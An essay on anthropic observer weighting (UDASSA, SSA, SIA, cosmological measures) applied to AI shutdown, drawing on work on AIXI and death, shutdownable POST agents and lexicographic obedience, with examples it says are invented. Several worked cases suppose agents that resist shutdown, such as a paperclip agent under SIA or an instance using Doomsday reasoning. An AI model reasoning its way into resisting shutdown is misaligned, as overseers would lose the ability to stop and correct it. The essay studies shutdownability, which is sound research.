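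## An AI agent that counts missing probability as its own shutdown

Description-length weighting, like a cutoff measure, gives finite weights to infinitely many observers, but the weights depend on the choice of a computer instead of a clock. An observer's weight halves with each extra bit the computer needs to pick it out. AIXI, a theoretical learning agent, uses weights of this kind for all its predictions, and its probabilities can sum to less than one. If we treat the missing probability as the agent's chance of dying, the agent may avoid or seek its own death depending on where the designer puts zero on the reward scale. The examples below that apply observer weights to shutdown are invented, and none of the works cited makes that application.

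### Weights from the length of a description

Ray Solomonoff's method of prediction, published in 1964, can start from a universal machine, a computer that can run any program. Suppose someone chooses each bit of the program by tossing a coin. *Summary of UDASSA* defines the weight of a string of bits as the probability that the machine prints that string when it runs the program. A particular 100-bit program has probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰ and a particular 101-bit program has half that, so strings with short programs get most of the weight.

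Finney (2005), in *UD + ASSA*, combined this distribution with an "absolute self selection assumption". Roughly, you should reason as if you had been picked at random from all possible observers, using these weights. The proposal was later named UDASSA, and a wiki page with that title credits the original idea to Wei Dai, who gave it up in favour of updateless decision theory, a form of the policy view.

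Suppose the operators in an infinite universe form a numbered list. Writing the number n takes about log₂ n bits. The program must also mark where the number ends, which it can do with about 2 log₂ log₂ n further bits. The nth operator's weight is then about

2^−(log₂ n + 2 log₂ log₂ n) = 1/(n (log₂ n)²).

These weights have a finite sum. The list starts at n = 2, because the formula fails at 1, and can be divided into blocks that run from 2 to 3, 4 to 7, 8 to 15 and so on. Block k has 2ᵏ operators with weights of at most 1/(2ᵏk²), so its total is at most 1/k², and 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … adds up to about 1.64. The actual total is about 1.01. Weights of 1/n would have an infinite sum, because every block would add at least 1/2.

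The weights give every operator a probability, and with payoffs of +10 and −100, the weighted value of running the AIs no longer depends on the order of addition. But the weights don't solve the problem of unlimited stakes. If the payoff to operator n is n units, each term is 1/(log₂ n)² and the sum is infinite again.

They also do not settle who comes early in the list, which depends on the machine. Suppose an operator is in one of two places. Machine A needs 200 bits to pick out the place with a safe AI and 204 bits for the one with a harmful AI. The odds favor the safe place by 16 to 1, the probability of harm is 5.9 percent, and running the AI is worth about +3.5. Machine B needs one bit fewer for the harmful place. The odds fall to 8 to 1, the probability of harm rises to 11.1 percent, and running the AI is worth about −2.2, which reverses the decision.

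Such disagreements are limited because any universal machine can imitate another by running a translation program, so description lengths differ by at most the length of that program. King and Ravid, who edited another page titled *UDASSA*, describe a similar guarantee: the likelihood ratio between UDASSA and a rival sampling rule has a bound that depends only on the rival's complexity. A 20-bit translation program still allows odds to differ by a factor of about a million. In ordinary prediction, enough data would outweigh that factor, but here it can't because the two places supply exactly the same evidence.

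The distribution also rules some things out in advance. Finney (2005), in *Problems with the Universal Distribution*, discusses Dai's challenge that it gives probability zero to halting oracles, although nobody is absolutely certain that they can't exist. These are hypothetical devices that can tell whether any program will ever stop. Dai (2007), in *against UD+ASSA, part 2*, worried that people would build the distribution into an AI as its prior, and that the AI could then never accept that something non-computable exists, whatever it observed.

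### Why AIXI's probabilities fall short

AIXI was Marcus Hutter's attempt to define an ideal learning agent. At each step it takes an action and receives a percept, made up of an observation and a reward. It considers every environment that a program can describe and gives each a starting weight of 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the length of its shortest description. It updates these weights as percepts arrive, then follows the policy with the highest expected reward, usually counting later rewards for less. No real computer could carry out this calculation.

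A program that predicts the agent's percepts may have to describe a whole world and then say where in that world the agent is. That location works like an observer's address in UDASSA, so AIXI can favour some of its possible locations over others just because they are easier to describe. Simulators could exploit this by making their copies of the agent easy to find.

Some programs print a few percepts and then run forever without printing another. No general method can identify all of these programs, so AIXI has to keep them in the mixture. After a given action, its probabilities for the possible next percepts may therefore add up to less than 1, such as 0.9. Mathematicians call such a distribution a semimeasure.

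In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) propose reading the missing 0.1 as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying at that step. AIXI chooses each action in response to the latest percept, so without another percept it can't act again. They compare this with a more familiar model of death, a state that the agent can never leave and in which every percept is the same, and prove that any policy has the same value under both models if the reward in the death state is 0. An agent with missing probability therefore behaves as if death had a reward of 0, even though nobody specified that reward.

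### Lowering every reward by one

Suppose an agent will receive one more reward, and can choose between an action that loses 10 percent of the probability and one that loses none. If the reward is 0.5 either way, the first action is worth 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 and the second is worth 0.5, so the agent chooses the second. If the designer lowers every reward by 1, the two actions are worth 0.9 × (−0.5) = −0.45 and −0.5, so the agent chooses the first.

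With ordinary probabilities, subtracting 1 from every reward would lower the value of both actions by 1 and leave the agent's preference unchanged. Here it lowers one action's value by 0.9 and the other's by 1, because the implicit reward for death stays at 0. Solomonoff suggested dividing the remaining probabilities by their sum so that they add up to 1. Both actions are then worth 0.5 before the subtraction and −0.5 after it, so the agent is indifferent in both cases.

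Martin and colleagues prove the two extreme cases for an agent that already knows the true environment. If rewards are never negative and some available action has a value other than zero, the agent won't take an action that means certain death. If all rewards are negative, it will take such an action whenever it can. Death is the worst possible outcome when rewards range from 0 to 1 and the best when they range from −1 to 0.

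"Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence" suggests that a designer could use this as a tripwire. An agent with negative rewards would destroy itself once it became capable of doing so, and the designer wouldn't need to define a forbidden level of intelligence. The paper also acknowledges that an agent looking for a way to die may do a lot of damage in the process. Another problem is that an operator's shutdown may not end the agent's percepts. If the operator may restart the system later with its memory intact, the predicted history continues after a pause, and the theorems about death don't apply to that pause.

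### What survival teaches the agent

Real agents don't know their environment at the start. Martin and colleagues show that AIXI's estimate of its risk of death tends to zero in a safe environment. But in a computable environment that is dangerous, the estimate also tends to zero for as long as the agent survives.

AIXI compares the dangerous environment with a normalised copy, which predicts the same percepts but never ends. Whenever AIXI survives a step on which it could have died, it gives the copy more weight. Only its death could be evidence against the copy, and it can't learn from that. If the two environments start with equal weight and every step carries a 10 percent risk of death, then after 50 steps the odds in favour of the dangerous one are 0.9⁵⁰, or about 1 to 194, which is a probability of about 0.5 percent.

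This conclusion depends on how one counts observers. Suppose a developer starts 10,000 copies at once in identical, separate environments. After 50 steps, about 52 copies are still running if the environments are dangerous, and all 10,000 are if they are safe. SIA therefore puts the probability of danger at 0.5 percent, the same as AIXI's. SSA, with only the copies still running in the reference class, leaves it at 50 percent, because at least one copy was almost certain to survive either way. An operator who can see which copies have stopped doesn't have to choose between these answers.

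AIXI doesn't necessarily conclude that it is immortal, because an agent comes to ignore risks only by taking them and surviving. Martin and colleagues describe an environment where one action is always safe and another amounts to jumping off a cliff. The agent never jumps, so it never sees anything that distinguishes this environment from one where jumping is harmless, and it can go on expecting to die if it jumps.

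### Missing probability as ignorance

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, write that they know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match a real chance of death. A program may stop printing because it is a bad predictor, not because the agent has died in the world it describes. They therefore suggest treating the missing probability as ignorance about what happens next.

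On this view, a semimeasure represents a set of probability distributions, each dividing the missing 10 percent differently among the possible continuations. The agent can evaluate an action by its lowest expected utility over the set, which is given by a formula called the Choquet integral. If the lowest possible reward is 0, the worst continuation gives zero reward, and the result equals AIXI's usual value. The two interpretations give different values when the range of rewards changes.

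The table shows three treatments of the earlier example. Rewards range from 0 to 1 before the change and from −1 to 0 after it. Each cell gives the value of the action that loses 10 percent, then the value of the action that loses nothing.

| Treatment of the missing 10 percent | Reward +0.5 | Reward −0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Death, with reward 0 | 0.45 against 0.5: avoids the loss | −0.45 against −0.5: seeks the loss |
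| Normalisation | 0.5 against 0.5: indifferent | −0.5 against −0.5: indifferent |
| Ignorance, judged by the worst case | 0.45 against 0.5: avoids the loss | −0.55 against −0.5: avoids the loss |

The worst-case agent's choices no longer change when the designer shifts the scale, but it always avoids missing probability. If missing probability did correspond to shutdown, the agent would always have a motive to resist being shut down.

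The interpretation can also change which risks an agent takes. In an example from Wyeth and Hutter, one action always gives a reward of 1, and the other gives a reward of 2 but has a one-half chance of ending the interaction first. The first reward has weight 1/2, the next 1/4, and so on. Always choosing the safe action is worth 1, and always choosing the risky one is worth 2/3 if an ending means death with reward 0. If an ending means ignorance, the agent counts the lowest possible reward, which is 1, for each step after the ending. The risky policy is then worth 4/3, so the agent prefers it.

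Wyeth and Hutter concede that ignorance doesn't by itself justify pessimism and suggest looking for a principled form of normalisation instead. They report that worst-case values do have a technical advantage because, under suitable conditions, a computer can approximate them from below. This isn't generally possible for the death interpretation when rewards can be negative.

Observer weights still matter on either reading because they affect how much probability is missing. Suppose the risky action gives a reward of 0.6 instead of 0.5, and the lowest possible reward is 0. If 10 percent of the probability is missing, the action's value is 0.54 and the agent takes it. If another reference machine gives more weight to the programs that stop, so that 20 percent is missing, the value is 0.48 and the agent refuses. Normalisation removes this effect, but the reference machine still affects the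 probabilities of the remaining percepts.

Wyeth and Hutter also let the designer replace rewards with a general utility function over whole histories, including histories that end. Some utility functions leave the agent with no best policy. In one of their examples, an agent gets 1 − 1/t for taking a certain action for the first time at step t, so waiting another step is always better. If the action were shutting itself down, such an agent might put it off forever. A designer could also give an early death the same utility as a longer life, but then any small improvement to either would make the agent prefer it.

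### Agents with no preference about when they stop

That fragile balance matters because of Thornley's earlier proof that an agent with a preference about its shutdown button will try to influence the pressing. Thorstad lists the six assumptions behind the proof:

- A preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available.
- Preferences are transitive.
- A higher chance of the better of two lotteries is better.
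- Moving probability between equally good lotteries makes no difference.
- The agent plans by predicting its own later choices and working backwards.
- The agent cares about what follows from interfering with the button, but not about the interference itself.

An agent with complete preferences can be neutral about shutdown only if it ranks a short life and a long one as exactly equally good. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) therefore proposes agents with incomplete preferences. A trajectory is a possible life of the agent, and its length is the number of steps before shutdown. The agent has preferences between many trajectories of the same length but none between trajectories of different lengths. It reliably picks the better of two equally long trajectories, and picks at random between a short one and a long one, no matter how much either is improved.

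People have gaps like this on a smaller scale. Someone may choose at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and also between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, yet always choose mint with chips over plain mint. To create such a gap in an AI, Thornley and his coauthors give it less reward for repeatedly choosing the same length and hide its earlier choices from it. They report that this works for simple agents.

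An agent that chose at random between allowing and resisting shutdown would be useless, but Thornley argues that a capable agent won't face that choice. Whatever it does, it should give every length some probability, because it could never revise a probability of zero. Its options are then lotteries that differ only in how likely each length is. Thornley argues that the agent won't give anything up to make one length more likely, just as someone who doesn't care which flavour of ice cream she gets won't bribe the seller to make one flavour more likely. He calls this property Neutrality.

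In his example, a misaligned agent wants paperclips. If it allows shutdown, it makes one paperclip now and has a 10 percent chance of surviving to make two more. If it resists, it makes none now but has a 90 percent chance of making two later. Resisting yields more on average, 1.8 paperclips against 1.2. But allowing shutdown yields one more paperclip whether the agent's life is short (1 against 0) or long (3 against 2), so a neutral agent allows it.

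With some further conditions, Thornley derives a stronger property, Neutrality+. An agent with this property adds up an option's expected utility at each length, ignoring how likely each length is. This lets it invest by giving up money now for more later. An option that earns $1 immediately and nothing later totals 1 + 1 = 2 over the two lengths, while one that earns nothing immediately and $3 later totals 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent prefers the second.

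If there is no limit on how long the agent may run, this total can be infinite. Thornley notes that a designer can handle infinitely many lengths by carefully setting the scale of utility at each length. Weights of 1/(n (log₂ n)²) would keep the total finite if utility has an upper limit, but not if it grows by one unit per step. In that case, weights of 2⁻ⁿ would work. The designer chooses these weights, so they don't have to come from a theory of observers.

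### Where copies can still affect a neutral agent

Thornley's argument requires that resisting shutdown leave the agent worse off at some trajectory length and no better off at any other. He describes an exception in which surviving after an attempt to resist is evidence that the agent is powerful and can therefore expect to achieve more. Whether this exception applies can depend on the observer weights.

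Suppose the paperclip agent doesn't know which of two companies runs it. One has tight security and runs one copy of the agent, and the other has weak security and runs ten. The prior probability of weak security is 1 percent. If the agent allows shutdown, it makes one paperclip at the first step and has a 10 percent chance of surviving at either company. If it resists, it makes none at the first step, and its chance of surviving is 90 percent under weak security and 10 percent under tight security. If it survives, it makes ten more paperclips under weak security and two more under tight security.

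Under SSA, with only the copies in the reference class, the probability of weak security stays at 1 percent. In a long life, the agent expects 3.08 paperclips after allowing shutdown and 2.67 after resisting. Allowing is also better in a short life, so the agent allows shutdown. Under SIA, the probability of weak security starts at 9.2 percent. Surviving an attempt to resist raises it to about 48 percent, and in a long life the agent expects 5.81 paperclips after resisting and 3.73 after allowing. This gain outweighs the one paperclip lost in a short life, so under Neutrality+ the agent resists.

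Thornley expects such cases to cause little trouble. Surviving after a feeble attempt would be even stronger evidence of power than surviving after a serious one, so the agent should prefer feeble attempts. In his example, the agent's attempt raises its chance of survival by only 0.01 percentage points. He adds that the effect fades as the agent learns how powerful it is, and that people can make the agent give up more to resist. The point about feeble attempts also applies to the two companies, but the point about learning is weaker there, because copies with identical evidence can't find out which company runs them until something distinguishes the two.

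A neutral agent may also manage the news by binding itself in advance to resist shutdown if it receives good news. Suppose a coin toss will determine whether its later work is worth $3 or nothing. If the agent builds a robot that will protect it only when the work is valuable, a long life is more likely to be a valuable one. In Thornley's figures, this raises the expected value of a long life from $2.50 to $3.33 and leaves the expected value of a short life unchanged. He thinks the cost of building the robot will usually prevent this. An agent that could easily copy itself might have a simpler way to bind itself, although he points out that exact copies would be neutral too.

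Neutral agents are also reckless. One that cares only about its user's bank balance would steal $2 rather than earn $1, even if stealing made it 99 percent likely to be shut down before it could earn another $100. Thornley answers that people can shut it down and retrain it to care about the law.

### The cost of neutrality and the force of a request

Thorstad compares the neutral agent to a tax dodger who reasons that he'll be richer for not paying if he goes to jail, and richer for not paying if he doesn't. The dodger overlooks that paying makes jail less likely. Thorstad applies the comparison to experiments by Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026), who trained agents to collect coins in small grid worlds where pressing a button gives them more time. The agents learned to collect nearly as many coins as possible for each length of game while choosing the length at random. But an agent that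 ignores length gives up the extra coins in longer games, and the designer of a grid can make that loss as large as he likes. Thorstad calls this loss a safety tax and doubts that the evidence of shutdown resistance justifies it.

He prefers to ask what an agent does after somebody requests a shutdown. His dog would rather eat something disgusting from the pavement than leave it, but drops it when told to. Similarly, an AI may prefer to keep running until someone asks it to stop. The request is evidence that continuing would be harmful, and an agent that cares about people's wishes has another reason to obey. Such an agent violates the last of the six assumptions, because it minds interfering with the button once someone has requested a shutdown.

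Observer weights can weaken a shutdown request as evidence of harm. Suppose the prior probability of harm is 5 percent, and a request is five times as likely if the system is harmful. The safe world contains ten copies of the system, the harmful world contains one, and each copy receives the same request. Under SSA, with only the system's copies in the reference class, the request raises the probability of harm to 20.8 percent. Running is then worth about −12.9, so the agent shuts down. Under SIA, the probability of harm is only 2.6 percent and running is worth about +7.2, so an agent that treats the request purely as evidence ignores it. An agent that also values obedience at more than 7.2 units still complies. Thorstad's account is therefore more robust when it relies on respect for the request than when it relies on the request as evidence.

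### Putting shutdown ahead of every task

A designer could make obedience worth more than any task. Benavoli and colleagues examine this by giving the robot a bonus for stopping when told to stop and staying on when told to stay on. The bonus has to depend on the instruction, or the robot would always favour the same state. If the training data leave out what the human asked for, the robot learns whichever preference is more common.

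A finite bonus fails if the robot has enough tasks left. If every task is worth 10 and the bonus is 100, the robot obeys when it has nine tasks left but not when it has eleven. Copies create the same problem if the robot counts the work of all of them but only one bonus. An infinite bonus also fails, because infinity plus 10 is no larger than infinity plus 5, so the robot could no longer tell a good way of doing its work from a bad one.

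Benavoli and colleagues instead use a lexicographic utility, under which the robot compares options by obedience first and considers the tasks only if the options tie on obedience. No number of tasks can then outweigh one shutdown instruction. This ranking violates the Archimedean axiom, which Russell and Isaacs also decline to treat as a requirement of rationality.

Such rankings are a problem because they let even a tiny risk to a higher priority outweigh any gain on a lower one. A robot with an absolute rule against killing could never drive a car to fetch coffee, since driving always carries some risk of a fatal accident. Benavoli and colleagues think shutdown is easier to handle, because the instruction is clear and engineers can prepare for its consequences, for example by having a pilot ready when an autopilot switches off.

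Observer weights can't affect whether the robot obeys a request it knows, but they matter a great deal when it doesn't know what the human has asked it to do. Suppose a garbled message reaches every running copy. With a prior probability of 60 percent, there is one copy and the human wants it to stop. Otherwise there are ten copies and the human wants them all to continue. Under SSA, with only the copies in the reference class, there is a 60 percent chance that stopping would obey the human, so the robot stops. Under SIA, that chance is 0.6/(0.6 + 4), or 13 percent, so it continues. Because the robot puts obedience first, even a million lives depending on its task would not change either choice. The robot would do better to ask the human to repeat the message, if its design allows it to wait for an answer.

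## Whether cosmology should be allowed to change the decision

An operator might refuse to let any theory of the whole universe affect a decision about the machine in front of her. There are at least three demands she could be making:

- Stable beliefs: her probabilities change only when she gets new information.
- Local odds: for an experiment inside a laboratory, her probabilities match the chances that people measure there, so a fair coin keeps its 50 percent.
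- Separability: her ranking of the options ignores regions that no option affects.

The philosopher Derek Parfit gave an argument for separability. If the goal is to raise the average welfare of everyone who ever lives, then whether a couple should have a child depends partly on how well the ancient Egyptians lived. Parfit thought research in Egyptology couldn't be relevant to that choice. An operator who counts observers in distant galaxies when deciding whether to shut down an AI system may be making a similar mistake.

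None of the works discussed below applies these demands to shutdown, and the payoffs are invented.

### Olum's card machine

Olum makes stable beliefs an axiom, but only for periods in which no observer's life could have begun or ended, because in other periods the mere passage of time can be informative. Suppose a heart patient is equally likely to have a minor problem or one that she probably won't survive. If she wakes up after the operation, she should think the problem was probably minor. Someone who knows that a machine will duplicate him if a coin landed heads may also revise his probability of heads once the time for duplication has passed. Olum's second axiom is that observers who are together and have the same evidence must agree on the chance of anything they can all observe.

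He then describes a machine that creates three people every hour, forever, in identical bedrooms around a shared living room. One has a blue card in his pocket and the other two have red cards, but none of them has looked. They all know how the machine works, but not when it created them, because each bedroom clock starts at 12:00. The three can talk, and they know that exactly one of them has a blue card. Since they have the same evidence, a measure must give each the same probability p of having it, so 3p = 1 and p = 1/3.

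The machine now closes the doors and silently rearranges the bedrooms into apartments for two. It pairs each of the two red-card holders from hour N with one of the blue-card holders from hours 2N − 1 and 2N. The reds from hour 5, for example, join the blues from hours 9 and 10. Everyone gets a partner, and every pair has exactly one blue card. Most of the reds' partners don't exist yet, so the machine slows down time in those reds' rooms while they wait. When the doors open, every clock reads 12:30. The same reasoning as before now gives 2p = 1, so p is 1/2.

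Nobody learned anything between the two clock readings, since they all knew that the doors would open at 12:30 whatever the colour of their card. No life began or ended in that time either. The first axiom therefore keeps the probability at 1/3, but the second requires 1/2, so no measure can satisfy both.

Suppose each person is an operator, and a blue card means that her AI is safe. Running the AI is worth +3 if it is safe and −2 if it isn't, so the expected value of running it is 5p − 2, where p is her probability that it is safe. At 12:00 this is −0.33, and she should shut the AI down. At 12:30 it is +0.5, and she should let it run.

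The policy view doesn't settle the question. Running every AI makes each group of three worse off by a total of 1 but each pair better off by a total of 1, and the threes and the pairs contain exactly the same AIs. Description-length weighting doesn't settle it either. If it gives the three people from each hour equal weights, the blues have a third of the total weight at both times. But then the two members of a pair can't agree, because each thinks the other is twice as likely to have the blue card.

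### Giving up one of the axioms

A cutoff in time can break either axiom, depending on what it counts. If it counts everyone who reaches a given clock reading before a certain hour of the machine's operation, a third of the people who reach 12:00 by then have blue cards. But many people with red cards are still waiting for partners at the cutoff, so half of those who reach 12:30 have blue cards, and the probability of having one changes without new information. If the cutoff instead uses each person's creation time plus the time she has experienced, that probability stays at 1/3, but some of the people it counts will be talking to partners it leaves out. Each person must then consider the possibility that, in Olum's words, "My card is red and your experiences don't count."

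Both axioms hold if the cutoff is a real end of time, as Bousso and colleagues propose. If everything ends after ten hours, the machine has made 30 people, ten of them with blue cards. Twenty find partners, including all ten blues, and the other ten never see their doors open. So reaching 12:30 is evidence of having a blue card. But such a universe is finite, so it didn't need a measure. Olum doesn't think our failure to find sensible probabilities for an infinite universe shows that the universe is finite. He adds that one could just as well conclude that the universe is a simulation on a very large computer.

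He also considers whether real eternal inflation might avoid the problem, since it produces new regions exponentially while the machine works at a steady rate. But he shows that a version of the machine with exponential growth has the same flaw. Pocket-based measures do better. They give each pocket universe a weight and then count observers within it, so they never cut off a life partway through, and in simple cases they satisfy both axioms. But a pocket that expands forever eventually contains infinitely many Boltzmann brains, observers that form by chance in nearly empty space, and these outnumber ordinary people. Some pocket-based measures also give more weight to universes whose density varies far more or far less than our universe's does. Pockets also collide, which leaves conditions inside them too uneven for the method to work.

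Guth and Vanchurin would give up the first axiom and let probabilities change as time passes. Olum objects with an example. You are outside a house with two doors, exactly one of which is locked. A measure gives the front door a 99 percent chance of being the unlocked one, but you know that at 12:00:10 it will give that chance to the back door instead, although nobody will touch the locks. At 12:00:01 a tiger appears, and each door is ten seconds away. If you run to the front door, you will be almost sure when you arrive that it is locked. If you run to the back door, as Olum thinks Guth and Vanchurin would advise, you set out almost sure that it is locked. He considers both choices nonsense.

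An operator with such beliefs can also lose money for certain. Suppose her AI is running at 12:00 but can't do any good or harm until after 12:30. She would pay 0.3 to switch it off, because she values running it at −0.33, and at 12:30 she would pay 0.4 to switch it back on. The AI would be running again and she would be 0.7 poorer, whatever the colour of her card. If she foresees this, she can refuse the first payment. But then she leaves on an AI that she thinks should be off, and she would pay up to 0.33 to switch it off and disable the switch so that she couldn't turn it back on.

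These are strong reasons to want stable beliefs, but giving up the second axiom also has a drawback. Two operators who have shared everything they know would each think the other's AI was more likely to be safe. If they could run only one of the two, each would recommend the other's.

### Two readings in one laboratory

Noorbala and Vanchurin found a conflict that arises without rearranging anyone. They consider an experimenter who takes one reading at the start of an experiment and another at the end. By the ordinary rules of probability, the chance of a particular pair of readings is the chance of the first multiplied by the chance of the second given the first. A cutoff in time can break this rule because an experiment that starts before the cutoff and finishes after it adds to the count of first readings but not to the count of completed pairs. The rule still holds if the cutoff leaves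 out the same share of every kind of experiment, but it may leave out more of some kinds than others.

The example has two kinds of region that expand at different rates, and the experimenter measures the expansion twice. The second reading always agrees with the first. Scale-factor clocks run faster where space expands faster, so an experiment of the same length is less likely to finish before the cutoff in a fast region. Suppose equal numbers of experiments start in slow and fast regions, and half of the slow ones but only a quarter of the fast ones finish in time. The chance that the first reading is "slow" is 1/2, but among experiments that finish, the chance that both readings are "slow" is 2/3.

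Suppose AIs are safe in fast regions and harmful in slow ones. Counting first readings gives a 1/2 probability that the AI is safe, while counting completed pairs gives 1/3. With the payoffs from the card machine, running the AI is again worth +0.5 under the first count and −0.33 under the second. These numbers are exaggerated. Between our region and one with a similar expansion rate, the real effect over an hour would be far too small to notice.

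The proper-time cutoff passes this test because an experiment of a given length takes the same proper time everywhere, but it fails if a coin toss decides how long the experiment lasts, as it did for the two sleepers. The temperature of the universe rules this cutoff out anyway, so passing the test doesn't guarantee that a measure is right. The stationary measure passes because it uses different cutoff times for different kinds of event. The causal diamond, a close relative of the causal patch, also passes, because any experiment that begins wholly inside the diamond finishes inside it. But if walls shield the laboratory from outside influences, the boundary can pass through the walls, and the diamond then fails the test.

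One repair is to count only completed experiments. Noorbala and Vanchurin reject it because its predictions for the first reading would differ from those of known local physics. They stress that the mathematics is consistent, because the conflicting numbers describe different collections of experiments. The contradiction comes from using them all as predictions for the same laboratory. They propose using the measure at most once, to set the odds for the initial state, and using local laws for everything after that. Cosmology could then influence an operator's starting probability of harm, but not the odds of any result in a test she later ran on the AI.

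### The Doomsday argument

SSA can change the odds of a fair coin even in a small, finite world. Suppose you know that you are among the first ten observers, and that a fair coin will decide whether there are only ever ten or eventually a thousand. If the reference class includes everyone, you were certain to be among the first ten in the small world but had only a 1 percent chance of it in the large one. The probability of the larger future therefore falls from 50 percent to

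0.01/(1 + 0.01), or about 1 percent.

If running an AI pays +100 with the larger future and −20 without it, its value falls from +40 to −18.8.

This is a form of the Doomsday argument. In its usual version, you treat your place in the order of human births as random. There is a 95 percent chance that you are not in the first 5 percent, and so a 95 percent chance that the total number of people who will ever be born is less than 20 times the number born so far. Roughly 100 billion people have been born to date, so that limit is about 2 trillion.

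An AI could apply the argument to itself. If the number of AI instances ever created doubles every year, an instance that counts only AIs as observers would assign a 50 percent chance that the total never doubles again. It would be 95 percent sure that production would stop, or at least slow sharply, within about four and a half years, even without evidence of a coming ban.

Counting observers could make an AI less willing to accept shutdown. Suppose an instance that cares only about its own survival is among the first million. There is a 10 percent chance that development stops at a million instances and a 90 percent chance that it continues to a billion. If development continues, the developer will restart the instance later, which is worth 10 to it. Resisting shutdown is worth 5 either way. With the ordinary probabilities, accepting is worth 9, so the AI accepts. Under SSA, with only AIs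 in the reference class, the chance that development continues falls to 0.9 percent. Accepting is then worth only 0.09, so the AI resists. If the class also includes the 100 billion humans born so far, the chance is about 89.9 percent and the AI accepts. Its decision therefore depends on whether it counts humans as the same kind of observer as itself.

SSA also seems to let people influence events that nobody can control. Bostrom imagined Adam resolving to have a child, which would lead to billions of descendants, unless a wounded deer limps past his cave. The Doomsday argument then implies that Adam should expect the deer. A developer could use the same trick. Suppose ten observers exist, an AI has a 50 percent chance of being harmful, and running it is worth +10 if it is harmless and −100 if it is harmful. The developer promises to create 990 more observers if the AI turns out to be harmful.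 Under SSA, the probability of harm falls to about 1 percent, so the promise raises the expected value of running the AI from −45 to +8.9 without making the AI any safer.

### Before or after you know your place

SIA doesn't have this problem if you know that you are among the first ten. Each world contains ten people who know this, so the probability stays at 50 percent. But if nobody knows their place yet, SIA gives a probability other than 50 percent.

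| Rule | Probability of the larger future, place unknown | Value of running | Probability once you know you are among the first ten | Value of running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSA | 50% | +40 | 1% | −18.8 |
| SIA | 99% | +98.8 | 50% | +40 |

Learning that you are early is strong evidence for the smaller world, because you were certain to be early there and unlikely to be early in the larger one. A rule that treats this as evidence can therefore give the two worlds the coin's odds either before you learn your place or after, but not both.

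Dorr and Arntzenius (2016), in *Self-locating Priors and Cosmological Measures*, choose "before". They study self-locating priors, which are the probabilities you should give to being one person or another before you take any evidence into account. For finite worlds, they propose that your prior probability of having some property should equal the expected share of all observers' time that goes to observers who have it. This is a more exact version of SSA. In their version of the incubator, a coin toss produces either one observer or a hundred. They accept that someone who finds she is in cell 1 should lower the probability of a hundred from 1/2 to 1/101.

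To end at 1/2, she would have had to favour the larger population before she knew her cell. Dorr and Arntzenius argue that she can't justify this by treating her own existence as evidence, because the probability of existing would have to rise in proportion to the number of observers, and no probability can exceed 1. The bias would have to be in her priors, even between outcomes with equal chances. They object to this with a version of the presumptuous philosopher argument, that anyone who thought the universe was finite would have to be confident that life evolves easily.

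The physicist Sean Carroll has made the opposite complaint, that reasoning like Dorr and Arntzenius's lets us rule out ten trillion intelligent lizards near the star Tau Ceti without using a telescope. They reply that if a theory predicted that nearly all humanlike creatures had DNA with more kinds of base pair than ours, the discovery that we have only two would count heavily against it. They don't see why features such as our lack of scales should count for less just because we learned about them earlier. They admit that their principle requires deciding who counts as an observer, and they would allow a range of reasonable answers or even degrees of observerhood.

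Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2026), in *Probabilistic inference in very large universes*, want the odds to match after you know your place. Their Principle of Self-Locating Indifference applies to an observer at a particular instant, and to everything she believes about herself and her surroundings. She should calculate probabilities as if chance had picked her, with equal odds, from all the observers with exactly those beliefs in a huge collection of universes generated by the theory. If P(U) is the theory's probability for universe U, n(U) the number of such observers in it, and m(U) the number for whom some claim is true, then the probability of the claim is

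Σ P(U)m(U) / Σ P(U)n(U).

In the example, one universe has probability 1/3 and contains a single observer with the right beliefs, who is about to have a heart attack. Another has probability 2/3 and contains two such observers, one of whom is about to have a heart attack. The probability that an observer with these beliefs is about to have a heart attack is (1/3 + 2/3)/(1/3 + 4/3), or 60 percent.

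Azhar and colleagues derive the weighting by number of observers from two assumptions. The first is that if you knew which universe was real, you should consider yourself equally likely to be any of the observers in it who share your beliefs. The second is that if you knew your number in a list of those observers, you should judge the possible universes by their ordinary chances, leaving out any too small to contain that number. Suppose one universe has a million such observers, another has one, and the two universes are equally likely. By the second assumption, the odds are even if you learn that you are number 1. By the first, you were equally likely to have any of the million numbers in the large universe, so before you learn your number, the odds must favour that universe by a million to one. The second assumption is very close to the demand for local odds, applied to someone who knows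 her place. Dorr and Arntzenius reject this assumption when they lower the probability in cell 1 to 1/101.

For shutdown, it seems more reasonable to match the odds after you know your place. An operator usually knows roughly when she lives, and the coin toss or test that matters may not have happened yet. It would be strange for her to tell the engineers that their fair coin is almost certain to land on one side because of people who may never exist.

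### Chances within a theory and doubts between theories

The Principle of Self-Locating Indifference gives the same probabilities as SIA within a single theory, but Azhar and colleagues deny that it commits them to SIA. They weight universes by how many observers they contain only when working out what one theory predicts. They don't give a theory a higher prior probability for predicting more observers, so they avoid the presumptuous philosopher problem.

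This distinction can decide what the ten identical operators should do, even when the worlds, payoffs and percentages are the same. If a single theory gives the harmful and safe worlds their chances of 5 and 95 percent, the principle agrees with SIA, and an operator who takes full responsibility for the loss should shut her AI down. If instead each world follows from a different theory, and she is 95 percent confident in the one that predicts safety, the number of operators no longer matters. The probability of harm stays at 5 percent, so she should let the AI run.

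It isn't always clear which case an operator is in. She may think the developer had a 5 percent chance of skipping the review, or she may doubt an account in which the review certainly took place. She could also combine that account and its rival into one theory with an unknown starting condition. If doing so changes her decision, the decision depends on how she divides her uncertainty into theories.

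Uncertainty about which theory is true can also bring back the Doomsday shift. Azhar and colleagues illustrate this kind of update with an invented disease. Under one theory, Earth has 100 million people who lack a certain gene and 100 billion who have it, while under a rival theory there are only the 100 million who lack it. A patient reacts badly to a drug that harms only people who lack the gene. This reaction had a probability of 1 in 1,001 under the first theory and was certain under the second, so it counts heavily against the first.

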